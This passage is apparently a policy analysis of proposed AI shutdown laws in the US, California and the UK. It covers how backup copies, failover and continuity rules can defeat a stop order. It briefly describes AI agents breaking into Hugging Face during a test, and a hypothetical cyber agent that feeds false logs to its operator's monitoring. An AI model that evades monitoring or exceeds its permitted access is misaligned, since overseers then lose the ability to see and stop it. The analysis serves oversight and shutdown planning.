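The draft does not mention replicas or failover. A court could reasonably read a duty to stop a system as covering every copy the company runs, and the Secretary would have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. But a company that had overlooked a standby copy could confirm in good faith that it had complied. The draft mentions foreign countries only in connection with investigations, so it leaves open whether an order applies to copies abroad. A cloud provider that sells access to another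 developer's model might count as a covered company, and the Secretary might then need to send an order to each such provider. A provider that only rents out machines would probably not be covered.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill. The draft may not have applied to that breach. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke in. The government could argue that an attack on an outside company is no longer part of a test. But most of the agents used a model OpenAI had not released, and the draft binds companies only for systems they offer to others.

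The reporting deadline could also be too long. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and until they do, the government may not know that it needs to order a halt.

### An AI system that its developer cannot reach

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case that would be harder for the bill to address. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, modifies it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs so that its monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer has no control over the modified agent or the machines.

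Under Lieu's draft, the Secretary could order the developer to act, but the developer could not reach this copy. The mid-sized firm could stop the copy but probably earns too little to be covered. The Secretary could change the definition of a covered company by rule, but could hardly do so during an emergency.

The government might then try to cut the power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly if private companies refused to act. The realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. Even after a cutoff, on-site backup power could keep the machines running, as it did in two recent events when data centers lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues consider cutting grid power a weak last resort, suited only to a system that runs on identifiable machines and cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere.

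They also criticize current proposals for settling who should decide on a shutdown while neglecting how to carry it out. This criticism is a little harsh on Lieu's draft, which requires a technical capability and checks on compliance. But the draft leaves the technical details to later rules, which would have to deal with copies, standbys and restarts.

### The Senate, California and the UK

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to stop an AI system with its developer. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to speed up the bill, and Senator Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for "drug prescription analysis".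 He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had already found no timetable for a vote on the bill or on two other AI bills in Congress.

Kennedy's bill would help when a company wants to stop its system but lacks the means, but not when the company refuses to stop it. Kennedy described the switch as a condition for selling an advanced model in the United States, so the requirement could also apply to foreign developers. His description leaves unclear whether the switch would have to stop copies running abroad.

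California has come closer to giving the state power over unwilling companies. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. On 18 September 2026, he ordered two state agencies to recommend ways of requiring one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order did not require any company to install anything, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

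The agencies reported in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they propose that developers prepare shutdown procedures, which independent experts would verify, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) explains that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The agencies also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the present 15 days, which is also the limit in Lieu's draft.

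Under California's proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control to issue an order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They could act before any harm occurred, whereas Lieu's draft requires an incident first. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed. A developer could challenge the order in court but would have to comply unless a judge suspended it.

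The governor's list of recommendations refers to shutting down models but does not distinguish between running copies, standbys and stored weights. It also does not specify what happens to copies outside California. Legislators could settle both points in a bill, which they can introduce from 7 December.

The UK government rejected amendments that would have created powers to shut down data centers. These powers would not have applied to copies of a workload running abroad, but they could have helped against an uncooperative developer whose machines were all in the UK.

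### Would a stop order break resilience law?

Resilience law would obstruct a halt if it required companies to keep the dangerous workload running and that requirement took priority over a stop order. The first condition holds only for some workloads. DORA and the British rules cover an AI model when a financial company relies on it for a regulated activity, such as checking payments for fraud. They do not require an AI developer to keep a training run or an unreleased research model running. NIS2 binds cloud providers, but it is meant to protect the provider's service, and a provider can stop one customer's program while its service continues.

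Even when the rules cover a workload, they seldom protect the specific program. A British bank with a 24-hour tolerance for disruption to payments must be able to restore payments within a day. If a regulator halts its fraud detector, the bank can stay within that tolerance by switching to older fraud-detection rules and holding suspicious payments for staff to check. If it cannot process payments without the detector, it will exceed its tolerance after a day. The bank would then be at fault for failing to prepare, because it already depended on the detector before the order.

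The duty to provide redundancy and the duty to shut down also often fall on different companies. When US export controls took two Claude models offline worldwide in June 2026, the order bound Anthropic. A European bank using Claude still had continuity duties, but these gave Anthropic no legal ground for keeping the models online.

Some existing continuity rules allow exceptions. Guidance from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority advises firms generally not to stay within an impact tolerance if doing so would breach another regulatory duty or increase the risk of harm to clients or markets. A lawful stop order seems to fit this exception, at least if it comes from a British authority. It is less clear whether an American order against a supplier would fit, since a British bank may have no duty to obey it.

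Under DORA, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial companies to suspend their use of a service from a technology provider that the EU has designated as critical. The supervisors must consider the risk to the companies' operations. They can stop banks from using a cloud-hosted AI model this way, but the provider may continue to run it for other customers.

The EU's AI Act covers both redundancy and shutdown. AI systems that it classes as high-risk will need a stop button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The act also mentions backup systems as one way to protect them against faults, but it does not explain how engineers should keep the backup from taking over after someone presses the button.

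None of these texts sets a general rule on whether a shutdown order or a continuity duty takes precedence. Lieu's draft comes closest, because an appeal would not suspend the order. It would also direct the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier model. Resilience law is therefore a weak legal ground for refusing a halt, though a bank's lawyers might still need hours to establish this if nobody had asked them beforehand.

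### Why compliant companies may still be hard to stop

The practical conflict is more serious than the legal one. Under DORA, a European bank has to test its recovery every year, and a supervisor can ask for the results. If failover is slow, the bank has to fix it. Supervisors don't ask under DORA how long the bank would need to stop its fraud detector everywhere and keep it stopped, so a manager with money for only one engineering project will probably spend it on recovery.

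Suppose the bank runs its fraud detector at provider A and keeps a standby at provider B to satisfy its exit plan. A government orders A to stop the detector. The bank's software treats the stoppage as an outage and starts the standby within minutes, as it did in the last annual test. Neither A nor the bank has disobeyed the order, but the detector is still running. The order would have worked better if it had named the model and applied to everyone able to start it.

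Redundancy of this kind can also give the bank false confidence. If A and B both run the same AI model, the bank can survive an outage at A, but an order to shut down the model would stop both copies. To keep operating under such an order, the bank needs a fallback that works without the model.

### Testing the stop and the fallback together

People who depend on AI have good reason to worry about a badly planned shutdown. A hospital may lose a tool that checks prescriptions, and TechRepublic notes that the House bill raises similar concerns for businesses. But keeping a system running does not help if it is causing the harm. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argues that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. Another supporter expects companies with reliable controls to win customers and deploy their agents in riskier settings. That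 may be true, but deployment in those settings would also increase the damage if the controls failed.

A law could keep a service available while still allowing the model behind it to be stopped. It would require the owner of an important AI workload to test a halt with normal failover switched on. Inspectors would check whether standbys started, count the copies still running at every provider, and wait longer than the usual recovery time to see whether any copies restarted. During the same test, a bank or hospital that relies on the model would run its service without it.

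The test of the fallback has to be long enough to show whether staff can keep up. Suppose a bank handles 200,000 payments a day. Its AI model flags 1% of them, or 2,000, for review by staff who can check 3,000 a day. The older rules used as the fallback flag 4%, or 8,000, so the backlog grows by 5,000 payments a day. In a one-hour drill, the backlog would reach only about 200 and might go unnoticed. After an 18-day halt, about as long as the suspension of Fable, it would reach 90,000. The bank could hire temporary staff, or check only the largest payments and accept more fraud, and either choice is easier to make before an emergency.

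The law would also have to state that obeying a valid stop order does not breach a continuity duty, provided the company had tested its fallback. Without that condition, companies could use a halt to excuse poor preparation. The order should cover every copy the company controls, including standbys and copies abroad, and forbid restarts until a named authority lifts it. Copies that other companies control would need separate orders, and any of those in other countries might also need foreign governments' help.

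Somebody independent has to judge the tests. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that Newsom's September order asked about a kill switch whose effectiveness outsiders would verify on an ongoing basis. Ongoing checks are better than a single demonstration, since engineers may add a region or a standby the following week. But auditors who depend on AI companies for work may hesitate to fail them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The experts advising California suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. It could then send the same auditors to test both the halt and the fallback, so that a company could not pass one test by doing worse on the other.
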